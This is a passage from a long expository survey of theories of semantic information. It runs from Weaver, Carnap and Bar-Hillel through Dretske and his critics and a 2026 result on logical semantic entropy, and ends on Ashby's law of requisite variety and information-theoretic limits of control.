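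## Logical measures of meaning, from Carnap and Bar-Hillel to 2026

Shannon set meaning aside, but Weaver hoped the theory would eventually help explain it. In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), the book version of Shannon's paper, Weaver divided the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately a system transmits symbols. The semantic problem is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is how well the meaning produces the conduct the sender wants. For example, every letter of a telegram telling a broker to sell at 50 may arrive correctly, but the broker may think of pounds when the sender meant dollars, or may understand the order and ignore it.

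In *The Mathematics of Communication* (Weaver, 1949), a version for general readers, Weaver argued that the technical level matters beyond engineering because the higher levels can use only the symbols that arrive, so Shannon's limits apply to them too. He imagined adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, which would decode each message a second time to recover its meaning, but he gave no formula for what it could recover.

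The papers of Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, are collected in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969) and mostly concern how brains represent information and how people exchange it. MacKay held that the meaning of a message lies in how it changes what the receiver is ready to do. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed becomes ready to take another road, while someone at home may not change their plans. This fits everyday experience, but it is hard to turn into a measure because nobody has a list of everything a driver is ready to do, whereas an engineer can count how often each letter occurs.

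### Counting the possibilities that a sentence excludes

In 1952, Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. It measures the content of sentences and leaves out the sender and receiver.

Their example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no facts and 2⁶ = 64 possible results. A *state-description* is a complete description of one result. The content of a sentence about the census is the set of state-descriptions it excludes.

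Carnap and Bar-Hillel then assigned a probability to each state. These are logical probabilities, which come from rules of symmetry (such as treating all three people alike) and not from counting how often anything happens. The probability m of a sentence is the total for the states in which it is true. They defined two measures:

content = 1 − m

information = −log₂ m

The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves c's sex and age open, so it is true in four of the 64 states. If all the states are equally probable, its m is 4/64, its content is 15/16 and its information is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, one for each fact it states.

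| Sentence | States left open | Content | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or a is not male | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b and c are not all young males | 63 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a is male | 32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| a is male and young, and b is female and young | 4 | 0.94 | 4 |
| All six facts | 1 | 0.98 | 6 |
| a is male and a is not male | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The two measures add up differently. On the first measure, "a is male" has a content of ½, but adding "a is young" raises the content by only ¼, because both sentences exclude the states in which a is an old woman. On the second, each sentence carries one bit and the pair carries two. Oddly, two sentences can also carry more information together on this measure than the sum of what they carry separately. If one sentence puts a person in one of 32 categories out of 64, and another puts the same person in a different set of 32, each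 carries one bit. If only one category belongs to both sets, together they carry six bits.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two ideas of the amount of information, and they kept a measure for each. Shannon's source coding theorem singles out one measure of uncertainty from Rényi's infinite family, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel had no comparable theorem for choosing between their two measures, and they didn't ask how many digits a sender would need.

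Carnap and Bar-Hillel showed that the average of their second measure, over a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, has the same form as Shannon's entropy. In one example, they calculated that a certain intelligence test would remove only 0.25 of the 1.5 bits of uncertainty about whether a man named Jones was bright, average or dull. Shannon's coding theorem would apply to such averages if the outcomes occurred as often as the logical probabilities suggest. Symmetry doesn't guarantee that they will, and the theorem would still cover only the frequency of messages and not their meaning.

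### Contradictions and logical truths

A contradiction excludes every state, so it has the largest possible content and an infinite amount of information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and wrote that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". They were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true.

At the other extreme, a logical truth excludes nothing and carries no information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave 17 × 19 = 323 as an example, and said the same of the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet at a point, for someone who already has Euclid's axioms. Their measure describes an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and immediately knows every consequence of what they know. They compared this receiver with the ideal gas in physics, which is a useful concept although no real gas is ideal. They also allowed that such sentences could be highly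 informative to real people in a psychological sense.

The comparison only partly works, because ideal and real receivers differ enormously for some problems. An ideal enemy who knows the statistics of English could read forty letters of a simple substitution cipher immediately, but a real one has to work out the solution, and the logical measures don't count that work.

The amount of information also depends on the choice of probabilities. If all 64 states are equally probable, finding that a and b are male doesn't make it any likelier that c is, so nobody can learn from experience. Carnap therefore preferred probabilities that favour populations whose members are alike. With these, the chance that c is male rises to two-thirds once we know that a and b are, and "c is male" then carries 0.58 bits instead of 1. The sentence about a and b in the table carries 4.32 bits instead of 4.

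Changing the language can also change how much information a sentence carries. In the census, "a is a boy" means that a is male and young, which carries two bits. In a language where "boy" is a basic term, the same sentence carries one bit, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave one bit to every basic sentence. They treated the choice of language partly as a matter of efficiency. A New Yorker might call the weather warm above 75 °F, cold below 40 °F and temperate in between. After moving to San Francisco, this person would say "temperate" nearly every day, and would do better to move the boundaries to 60 °F and 50 °F.

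Shannon's entropy also depends on how a designer models the source, but the designer can count the source's symbols, and a wrong model makes the code use extra digits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's 1952 theory has no comparable penalty for choosing "boy" as a basic term.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* reports that many people have found the results for contradictions and logical truths counterintuitive. In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed that a sentence must be true to count as information, a condition Fred Dretske had also imposed in 1981. Under this condition, a contradiction carries no information because it can't be true. The condition doesn't help with logical truths, since 17 × 19 = 323 is true in every state and so excludes nothing.

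It also creates new difficulties. Suppose someone hears that all three people in the census are young males, when in fact c is an old male. Five of the six facts are right, but strictly the listener has received no information. The amount of information also now depends on whether the message is true, which neither sender nor receiver may know. A telegraph company can't check whether a telegram is true before deciding how much capacity it needs, so this definition is even further from a coding theorem than the definition it was meant to fix.

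### A receiver who can reason

In 1953 Shannon wrote that entropy "can hardly be said to represent the actual information", and defined a distance between messages that is zero if each follows from the other. Lastras, Lenchner and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *New fundamental limits incorporating logical reasoning into Shannon’s information theory* and note that neither Shannon nor Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked out the consequences for communication systems. They then ask how many binary digits a sender must transmit so that the receiver can prove a particular sentence.

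In their model, Alice knows a sentence S and Bob knows a weaker sentence R, which follows from S. Alice wants Bob to be able to prove a sentence Q, which also follows from S. She can send him any sentence that follows from S and that he can combine with R to prove Q, so she doesn't have to send S or Q itself. For example, if Bob already knows the law of gravitation, Alice can send him Newton's law that acceleration is force divided by mass. He can then prove that, without air resistance, heavy and light objects fall equally fast.

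As in 1952, each sentence leaves some possible worlds open and excludes the rest. The number of worlds must be finite. Write p_S, p_Q and p_R for the average share of worlds that each sentence leaves open. The fewest digits needed, per possible world, is

Λ(p_S, p_R − p_Q)

where

Λ(a, b) = a log₂((a + b)/a) + b log₂((a + b)/b)

Lastras and colleagues call Λ the *logical semantic entropy*. It measures the information needed to sort the worlds that matter into two groups. Bob must keep open every world that S leaves open, a fraction *a* of the total, and exclude every world that R leaves open but Q doesn't, a fraction *b*. He can keep or exclude the others.

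Suppose there are ten yes-or-no facts, and so 1,024 possible worlds. Alice's sentence leaves open 11 per cent of them, Bob knows nothing, and Alice wants him to be able to prove everything she can. Then Q is the same as S, and Λ(0.11, 0.89) is 0.50 digits per world, or about 512 digits in total. Recording 1,024 flips of the 11 per cent coin, one for each world, takes the same number of digits.

In the 1952 theory, Alice's sentence carries only log₂(1/0.11) = 3.18 bits. About three binary digits would be enough if she were choosing from a list of nine non-overlapping sentences that together cover every world. But her sentence might leave open any set of worlds, and she has to tell Bob which one. If she knew all ten facts, her sentence would carry more information in the 1952 sense, but she could send it in ten digits.

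Now suppose that Alice only wants Bob to be able to prove a weaker sentence Q, which leaves half the worlds open. The limit falls to Λ(0.11, 0.5) = 0.42 digits per world, or 425 in total. They can approach this limit with a method like Shannon's random codebook:

1. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a long list of random sets of worlds. Each set includes each world with a probability of 0.11/0.61, or 18 per cent.
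2. Alice looks for a set that includes all of her 113 or so open worlds and none of the 512 that Q excludes. The chance that any particular set meets both conditions is about 2⁻⁴²⁵, so the list needs about 2⁴²⁵ sets.
3. She sends the set's position in the list, which takes about 425 digits.

This result is a coding theorem with both a method and a converse, and it answers a question that can be asked without mentioning Λ. The method works for any probabilities that fit the model. The converse assumes that chance decides separately for each world which of the sentences leave it open, but real knowledge is usually more orderly. If Alice only learned single facts, such as "the third answer is yes", she could send them in a few digits. For knowledge like hers, Λ would still be achievable, but it would not be a limit.

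### Three results

In the example, sending the whole of S takes 512 digits and sending exactly Q takes 1,024, but the shortest message that lets Bob prove Q takes 425. The set he receives includes Alice's 113 worlds and about 18 per cent of the 399 that don't matter, about 185 in total. Since Q leaves 512 worlds open, Bob can prove considerably more than Alice intended. Lastras and colleagues point out that this could be a security problem, because a sender who wants to reveal only Q has to send more digits.

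If Bob can already exclude half the worlds, the number of digits Alice needs to tell him everything she knows falls from 512 to about 389. The limit is the same even if she doesn't know which worlds he has excluded. They first exchange the sizes of their sets so that they can choose the right number of bins. Alice then assigns every possible set of worlds to one of these bins and sends only the number of the bin that contains hers. Bob searches that bin for the one set that fits what he knows.

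IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* calls this surprising, because the system discards detail, and a sender who discards detail usually benefits from knowing what the receiver knows. But when Alice doesn't know what Bob knows, the theorem applies only if Bob must be able to prove everything she can. He then recovers her set of worlds exactly and loses only the wording of her sentence. David Slepian and Jack Wolf found the same effect in 1973 for messages that the receiver must recover exactly.

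*Wrong beliefs.* The third result lies outside the main theorem. Suppose that no world fits both Alice's sentence and Bob's, and both accept that Alice is right. Bob can then start from the negation of his old belief, and the limit becomes Λ(p_S, 1 − p_R − p_S). The table compares this limit with the one that applies when Bob's beliefs are true but incomplete, for the case where Alice's sentence leaves open 10 per cent of the worlds.

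| Worlds that Bob's belief leaves open | Digits per world if Bob is uninformed | Digits per world if Bob is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| 11% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9.3 |

As Bob's belief becomes more specific, the ratio grows without limit. Lastras and colleagues say that this agrees with common intuition about opinionated people, though they also call the model an "unrealistic cartoon". The figures support a weaker conclusion. Correcting Bob never takes much more than 0.45 digits per world, and the ratio grows because an uninformed Bob with a specific true belief has almost nothing left to learn.

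### What the theorem leaves out

Part of the saving comes from ignoring wording. "If it rains, the match is off" and "either it stays dry or the match is off" exclude the same worlds, so Alice can send whichever takes fewer bits. The title of an earlier version, *Breaking through the classical Shannon entropy limit* (2025), overstates the result. Shannon's limit still holds for reproducing Alice's exact wording, which Bob doesn't need to do. Lastras and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the bits in an average English sentence establish its meaning and the other half its wording, and they warn against overstating the benefit.

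They tested practical methods on randomly generated sentences about ten yes-or-no facts, with 1,000 cases for each setting. The methods compressed the sentences several times more than standard programs such as gzip did. Those programs had the harder task of reproducing each sentence exactly, but the experimenters helped them by rewriting the sentences compactly and compressing all 1,000 together. The practical methods reach the theoretical limit only in special cases. They also require a complete list of worlds, which doubles with every added fact and soon becomes unmanageable.

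Bob is still an ideal receiver. To turn a sentence into the set of worlds it leaves open, he has to work out everything that follows from it, and Λ counts the digits he receives but not this work. Sending a hard theorem to someone who has the axioms therefore still takes no digits. Contradictions are not a problem, because Lastras and colleagues assume that Alice's sentences leave some worlds open on average.

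### Tokens instead of bits

In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), Bo Bai, an information theorist at Huawei, proposes a theory of meaning for language models. He argues that the bit has no meaning of its own and that the token should replace it as the basic unit. He treats a language model as a channel that feeds its output back into its input. His main quantity is *directed information*, a relative of mutual information that counts only what the input so far adds to the prediction of the next output.

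For the first stage of training, Bai derives a version of Shannon's *rate–distortion function*, which gives the fewest digits a sender needs if the receiver tolerates a given amount of error. For later training, in which developers reward a model for good answers, he replaces the error with the reward. In his introduction, he offers the first function as a "unifying theoretical metric" for training. A coding theorem requires a method and a converse as well as a metric.

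Directed information, like entropy, depends only on probabilities, not on what the tokens mean. Meaning enters Bai's theory through the reward and through the distances between tokens. Bai represents tokens as lists of numbers, arranged so that tokens with related meanings lie close together, and measures errors in meaning by comparing these distances. Shannon had similarly let the designer of a speech system decide how bad each error is.

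## Explaining meaning and knowledge by information: Dretske and his critics, 1981 to the present

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske wanted to explain what information a signal carries, and then use this to explain how people come to know and believe things. He started from signals that nobody has interpreted. Logical measures of content, by contrast, apply to sentences, which someone has to understand before they can list the possibilities each one excludes.

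In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his book, Dretske complained that many cognitive scientists treat information as something that minds impose on meaningless events. Such a theory can't explain minds, because it assumes an interpreter from the start. In Dretske's view, tracks in the snow carried information about animals long before anyone could read them.

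Tracks carry information about animals because they depend on them in a regular, lawful way. A thermometer that reads 72 °F carries information about the room it hangs in because it wouldn't show 72 °F if that room were colder. Coincidence isn't enough, so the thermometer carries no information about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. Its reading would stay the same if the neighbour's heating failed.

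### One name on a memo

In one of the book's examples, an employer asks eight employees to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job. They choose Herman by a fair procedure and send the employer a memo with his name on it. The memo reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one, so it carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Now suppose the staff want to protect Shirley, who is in poor health, and write Herman's name whenever the procedure picks her. A memo with Herman's name then leaves it equally likely that the procedure picked Herman or Shirley, so it carries 2 bits. A memo with any of the six other names still carries 3. Herman's name appears a quarter of the time, so the average is 2.75 bits.

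This average is the mutual information between the choice and the memo, and it is all an engineer needs to design the system. But the employer has a single memo and wants to know who is coming. Dretske pointed out that we can average how much information several messages carry, but not what information they carry. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

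He therefore kept Shannon's conditional probabilities and dropped the averages. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

- the probability that s is F, given r and what the receiver already knows, is 1, and
- the probability given only what the receiver already knows is less than 1.

Suppose the staff protect Shirley by writing Herman's name on the memo if they pick her. A memo with Herman's name then carries the information that they picked Herman or Shirley. It doesn't carry the information that they picked Herman, even when they did. But an employer who already knows that they didn't pick Shirley gets the information that they picked Herman from the same memo.

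Critics noticed a circle in Dretske's account, because he defined information partly by what the receiver already knows and then defined knowledge in terms of information. He replied that the receiver's earlier knowledge came from earlier signals, and that tracing these back eventually leads to signals that required no prior knowledge. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), says that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details.

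### Why the probability has to be 1

Shannon's theory allows for errors, and even the line with 11 per cent errors carries half a bit per digit. Dretske argued that for his purposes any probability threshold below 1 would cause problems.

If a probability of 0.9 were enough for a signal to carry information, a signal could carry the information that a bird is male (probability 0.91) and that it is young (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is a young male, because the probability of both together may be only 0.83.

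Chains of signals would break too. If a sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound should carry the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske called this the *xerox principle*, after the idea that a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. With a threshold of 0.9, each link could pass at 0.91 while the whole chain failed. (The data processing inequality permits this kind of gradual loss.)

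He also wanted to preserve the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that the ball is red. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know before the draw that it will lose. If having the information is enough for knowledge, then neither person has the information, despite the high odds.

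Dretske defined knowledge, at least of things that people perceive, as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has promised to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If this pattern makes the person inside believe that the friend has arrived, the person knows it. If any knock would have produced the same belief, the person has a true belief but doesn't know, because the pattern that carried the information didn't cause the belief.

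This definition doesn't require reasons or evidence, so a dog can know things. Philosophers who define knowledge as justified true belief face a problem. A person can have excellent reasons for a false belief and infer from it something that happens to be true. The conclusion is justified and true, but the person doesn't seem to know it. Dretske's account avoids this problem because nobody can receive the information that something is so when it isn't.

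### No real channel is perfect

In *Probability and information* (1983), the philosopher Patrick Suppes called Dretske's requirement of probability 1 a mistake, because random error never disappears from real measurements. If he is right, Dretske's theory implies that people know almost nothing.

Dretske had expected this complaint. He answered that any statement about information takes some conditions as fixed, which he called *channel conditions*. A voltmeter's spring might go soft, but engineers don't count that possibility when they work out how much information the needle carries. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. Dretske admitted that choosing the channel conditions is partly a practical matter.

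This is a good answer to a sceptic who imagines demons at the door, but it works less well for ordinary mistakes. Scarantino's example is a street where children now and then ring a doorbell and run away. On that street, the bell doesn't carry the information that a visitor is at the door. Dretske could treat such pranks as too rare to count, but then he would have to explain why the six white balls in the bag do count.

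Dretske later gave up the demand for a law of nature and accepted any correlation that persists for some reason, but he still required it to be perfect. Scarantino drops that as well. In his theory, a signal carries information about something whenever it changes its probability, and the amount is

log₂ (p(s|r) / p(s))

where p(s) is the probability of s before the signal and p(s|r) the probability after it. Averaged over all signals and outcomes, this is Shannon's mutual information.

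The formula also corrects a flaw in Dretske's measure for single signals. His measure subtracts the uncertainty left by the signal from log₂(1/p(s)). Suppose the staff protect Shirley only one time in nine when the procedure picks her. A memo with Herman's name then makes it 90 per cent likely that Herman was picked and 10 per cent likely that Shirley was. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so Dretske's measure gives 2.53 bits about Herman and the same about Shirley, although the memo has lowered her probability from 12.5 to 10 per cent. Scarantino's formula gives 2.85 bits for Herman and −0.32 for Shirley.

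His theory fits the noisy signals that animals and people use, but it no longer explains knowledge, since a signal can carry information about an eagle without making it likely that an eagle is there.

### Where do mistakes come from?

Dretske held that false information isn't a kind of information, just as a decoy duck isn't a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a belief can't simply be a state that carries information.

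Dretske's solution was that a state can have the function of carrying information and fail to perform it. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water if they put it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns functions to brain states, but Dretske thought they acquire them through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some state in the child's head responds only to birds. If an aeroplane later triggers that state, the child falsely believes there is a bird.

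Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that theories of this kind face what he called the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces the problem with a cruder theory, in which a mental state represents whatever causes it. In its example, someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. Since both cats and crumpled paper cause the person's mental state, the theory implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the theory counts every apparent error as a correct representation.

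Dretske's theory avoids this only if the learning period excludes the wrong causes. Fodor objected that learning has no definite end. He also argued that if an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would presumably have said "bird", so even during learning the state depended on the presence of a bird or an aeroplane. One can reply that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then the state means "bird" partly because of corrections that never took place, and it isn't obvious which possible corrections should count.

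On Fodor's alternative account, aeroplanes trigger the child's state only because birds do. If birds stopped triggering it, aeroplanes would stop too, but birds would still trigger it even if aeroplanes didn't, so the state means "bird". Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation comparing Dretske and Fodor, concludes that neither proposal achieves what its author hoped, and that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't make error possible.

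### The function of a magnet

In 1986 Dretske turned to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Similarly, a state might represent whatever it has the function of indicating (his later word for carrying information).

He tested the idea on marine bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be an example.

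But he saw that this depends on how we describe the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate water without oxygen, they have misled the bacteria, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked properly and the bacteria were unlucky. Selection favoured indicating both, because the magnets could indicate oxygen-free water only by indicating the field's direction.

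As a first remedy, Dretske proposed that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting a thing can represent it. If a creature could learn to find safe water by light, by taste and so on, there would be no fixed list of signs that its state might stand for instead of the water. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete once the animal dies. The remedy also rules out error in senses that work from birth. By 1988 Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

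Dretske's strict definition of indication caused another difficulty. While selection is at work, a state can indicate birds only if it never occurs without a bird present. Fodor doubted that this happens often enough, since the state must be infallible while it acquires its function and become fallible afterwards. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith also concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought it pointed towards a better theory.

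Ruth Millikan had published an alternative in 1984 that doesn't need reliable correlation. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) explains her theory with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call, and the others, its "consumers", respond to it. The call's content is the circumstance in which their response helps them survive. If they respond by climbing trees, and this helped their ancestors survive when a leopard was nearby, the call means that a leopard is nearby. It can have this meaning even if most calls are false alarms, as long as the correct ones saved enough monkeys.

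For the bacteria, this approach favours oxygen-free water as the content, because swimming in the direction of the magnets helped their ancestors only when it led there. The bar magnet therefore causes a real error. But the theory is very different from Shannon's, because probabilities no longer determine the content and there is nothing to measure in bits.

Some critics think that all these theories make error too rare. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured, in which case our experience of colour would be wrong in the same way every time. Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all tie content to something that experience tracks in the world, so their theories have trouble allowing for such regular error. Philosophers also disagree about whether the project succeeded. A blog post,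 *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, reports a conversation with three philosophers who said nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem, though the post's own view is that the theories made important progress.

### Signals that begin without meaning

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, brought the probabilities back. In *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008), he uses a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A coin toss decides between two states of the world. A sender sees the result and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. A different act is correct in each state, and both players get a reward if the receiver chooses correctly.

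At the start the signals mean nothing. Skyrms shows how players can give them a meaning by trial and error, without understanding the game:

1. The sender has an urn for each state, with red and black balls for the two signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the two acts.
2. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act.
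3. If the act is right, both put back the ball they drew and add another of the same colour. Successful choices therefore become more likely.

Skyrms reports a proof that this process leads to perfect signalling with probability 1. Chance determines which signal comes to stand for which state. A model of evolution in which successful strategies spread through a population gives a similar result.

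Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states and of the receiver's acts. When signalling is perfect, each signal carries one bit about the state and one about the act. But it carries just as much if the receiver always chooses the wrong act. Skyrms therefore adds that the sender transmits the information perfectly only if the receiver acts as it would after seeing the state directly. This test doesn't require the players to have intentions, because their rewards determine which acts are right.

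*The flow of information in signaling games* (Skyrms, 2010) also defines a signal's content as a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each state. This generalises the philosopher's idea of a proposition. If the staff always protect Shirley, a memo with Herman's name raises the probabilities of Herman and Shirley by 2 bits each and rules out the other six, which corresponds to the proposition "Herman or Shirley". Signals that make some states likelier than others without ruling any out also have content, although no sentence of this kind expresses it exactly.

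Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) shows that the problem of explaining error comes back. Suppose a monkey gives nine in ten of its eagle calls when there is an eagle, and the tenth when there is none, to frighten others away from food. The call then makes an eagle 90 per cent likely. The content of a deceptive call is therefore not false, because it includes a 10 per cent chance that there is no eagle.

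Birch proposes to fix this by taking the content from the nearest stable arrangement in which senders use a different signal for each state. In that arrangement the call would occur only with eagles, so the deceptive call is false. He admits that this is seriously difficult to apply to real animals. A biologist would need to know how their signalling could evolve as well as how they signal now.

*Signals that make a Difference* raises the separate problem that Skyrms writes about information flowing through networks but measures only what signals carry. If two monkeys see the same eagle and both call, each call carries information about the other, although no information has passed between the monkeys. To measure flow, one has to ask what would change if someone interfered with a signal.

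### Information that a system needs to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert, at the Santa Fe Institute, base a measure on interference of this kind. Theories like Millikan's apply only to things with a history of selection, which excludes a newly built organism. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that covers any physical system and depends only on how the system behaves in its environment. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to continue existing.

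Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If someone moved them to random forests, their memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more of them would die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how many crumble, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would persist about as well as before. The birds' information about their surroundings therefore has a high value, while that of the rocks and hurricanes has almost none.

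To put a number on this, they measure how well a system keeps existing by the negative of its entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead.

Scrambling everything shows how valuable the information is, but not which part matters. To find that part, they scramble it partially, by treating some states of the environment as identical. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without changing the system's prospects. If an animal has 1,001 bits about its surroundings and needs only the one bit that locates its food, it has one bit of semantic information.

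In their worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and can eat food from one place away. It knows where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. But it can reach food in any of the three central places without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the agent's entropy five steps later by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times as much.

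Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their measure allows for misrepresentation, because the value of information can be negative. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. But the bacterium detects the food correctly and then does the wrong thing, so the fault seems to lie in its behaviour. A true belief can also be harmful, for instance if it leads an animal to real food in a trap. Dretske and Fodor were trying to explain how a state can be false, which is different from explaining how it can be harmful.

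The measure also leaves out most of what people would call meaningful. Someone who remembers the plot of a novel has information about the book, but scrambling that information would hardly affect their chances of survival, so almost none of it would count as meaningful.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge other limits. The scientist chooses how to measure existence, and low entropy is an imperfect choice because a rhinoceros and a human both have it, so turning one into the other would barely change the measurement. The result also depends on where the scientist draws the line between system and environment, on the starting probabilities, and on the period studied, since the birds' memories may have no value over an hour.

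They suggest making these choices less arbitrary by searching for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information. This could also define agency, with a physical system counting as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. A computer could then, in principle, find the agents in a description of the physical world without anyone pointing them out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert left it to future work to decide which of their measures such a search should use.

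## Information as a limit on control, from Ashby to empowerment, 1956 to 2005

By the mid-1950s, researchers far from telephone engineering were using Shannon's measures. *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial Shannon published in March 1956, named biology, psychology, linguistics, fundamental physics, economics and the theory of organization. He thought the theory drew attention partly because it was new and partly because it was linked to fashionable subjects such as computers, automation and cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Much of what other fields borrowed was vocabulary. Shannon warned that the field's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people realised that exciting words like "entropy" don't solve every problem. His colleague John Pierce later wrote, in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), that many of the first people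 to discuss the theory hadn't really understood it.

Shannon expected many of information theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields. But he asked researchers there to learn the mathematics and its use in communication first, and then to test each application by experiment. For instance, only experiments in many different situations, not a theorem, can establish that people sometimes behave like ideal decoders. He asked his own colleagues for less exposition and for a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

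The coding theorems justified entropy and capacity by proving that they limit compression and reliable communication. A measure borrowed from information theory can be tested the same way, by asking whether a theorem shows that it limits something people cared about before the measure was defined. Control is a good subject for this test because several researchers tried to prove such limits.

### Ashby's regulator

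W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester and hoped that a theory of regulation would help to treat patients. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) placed a regulator between disturbances and the variables that must stay within limits. For example, a thermostat keeps a water bath between 36 and 37 °C despite draughts and cold objects, and an automatic pilot keeps an aircraft level despite gusts and passengers walking around.

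Ashby noticed that a good regulator blocks information about disturbances from reaching the variable it controls. For example, if you can tell from a water bath's thermometer when someone opened a window, the bath's thermostat isn't working very well.

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits how much of the variety in disturbances a regulator can block. *Variety* is the number of distinguishable states, or the logarithm of that number. Suppose nine possible disturbances would heat a bath by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 degrees, and the regulator can cool it by 0, 3 or 6 degrees. Under each setting, different disturbances lead to different temperatures. At most three disturbances, one for each setting, can therefore end at the same temperature, so the nine disturbances must lead to at least 9/3 = 3 temperatures. In logarithms, the regulator can subtract at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits from the disturbances'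 log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. This regulator reaches the limit, since it can always bring the bath to 0, 1 or 2 degrees above the target.

Ashby found the law of requisite variety before he saw its connection with Shannon's work. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), he related it to Shannon's theorem about an observer who tells a receiver where the errors in a message are. These corrections can remove only as much uncertainty as the correction channel can carry, and the variety of a regulator's responses limits its control in the same way.

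Ashby's law passes the test, because people wanted to know how many settings a thermostat needs long before anyone measured variety. But the law depends on each setting turning different disturbances into different outcomes. Thick insulation doesn't meet this condition, because it makes every draught nearly harmless without any change of setting. *The Law of Requisite Variety* raises this objection, and adds that a bacterium copes with complex surroundings although it has only two actions, moving about at random more often or less often.

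The number of outcomes also doesn't measure how good they are. A regulator that can cool the bath by 0, 1 or 2 degrees can also leave just three temperatures, but these are 0, 3 and 6 degrees above the target. Ashby accounted for this by requiring a good regulator both to keep the variable within close limits and to make those limits the desired ones.

### What a measurement is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how much a controller gains by measuring a system before acting on it. They compared *open-loop* controllers, which act without measuring the system, with *closed-loop* controllers, which measure it first and choose an action based on the result. An open-loop controller is like a hand brake that grips equally hard whatever the car is doing.

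They measured success by how much the controller lowers the system's entropy. X is the system's initial state, X′ is its final state and C is the controller's choice. The entropy removed is H(X) − H(X′), and the information gathered is the mutual information I(X;C), which is zero for a blind controller.

A simple example is a controller that can only keep or flip a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the bit's entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. With a perfect sensor, it can flip the bit whenever it is 1, so the bit always ends as 0. The one bit of information from the sensor has then removed one bit of entropy.

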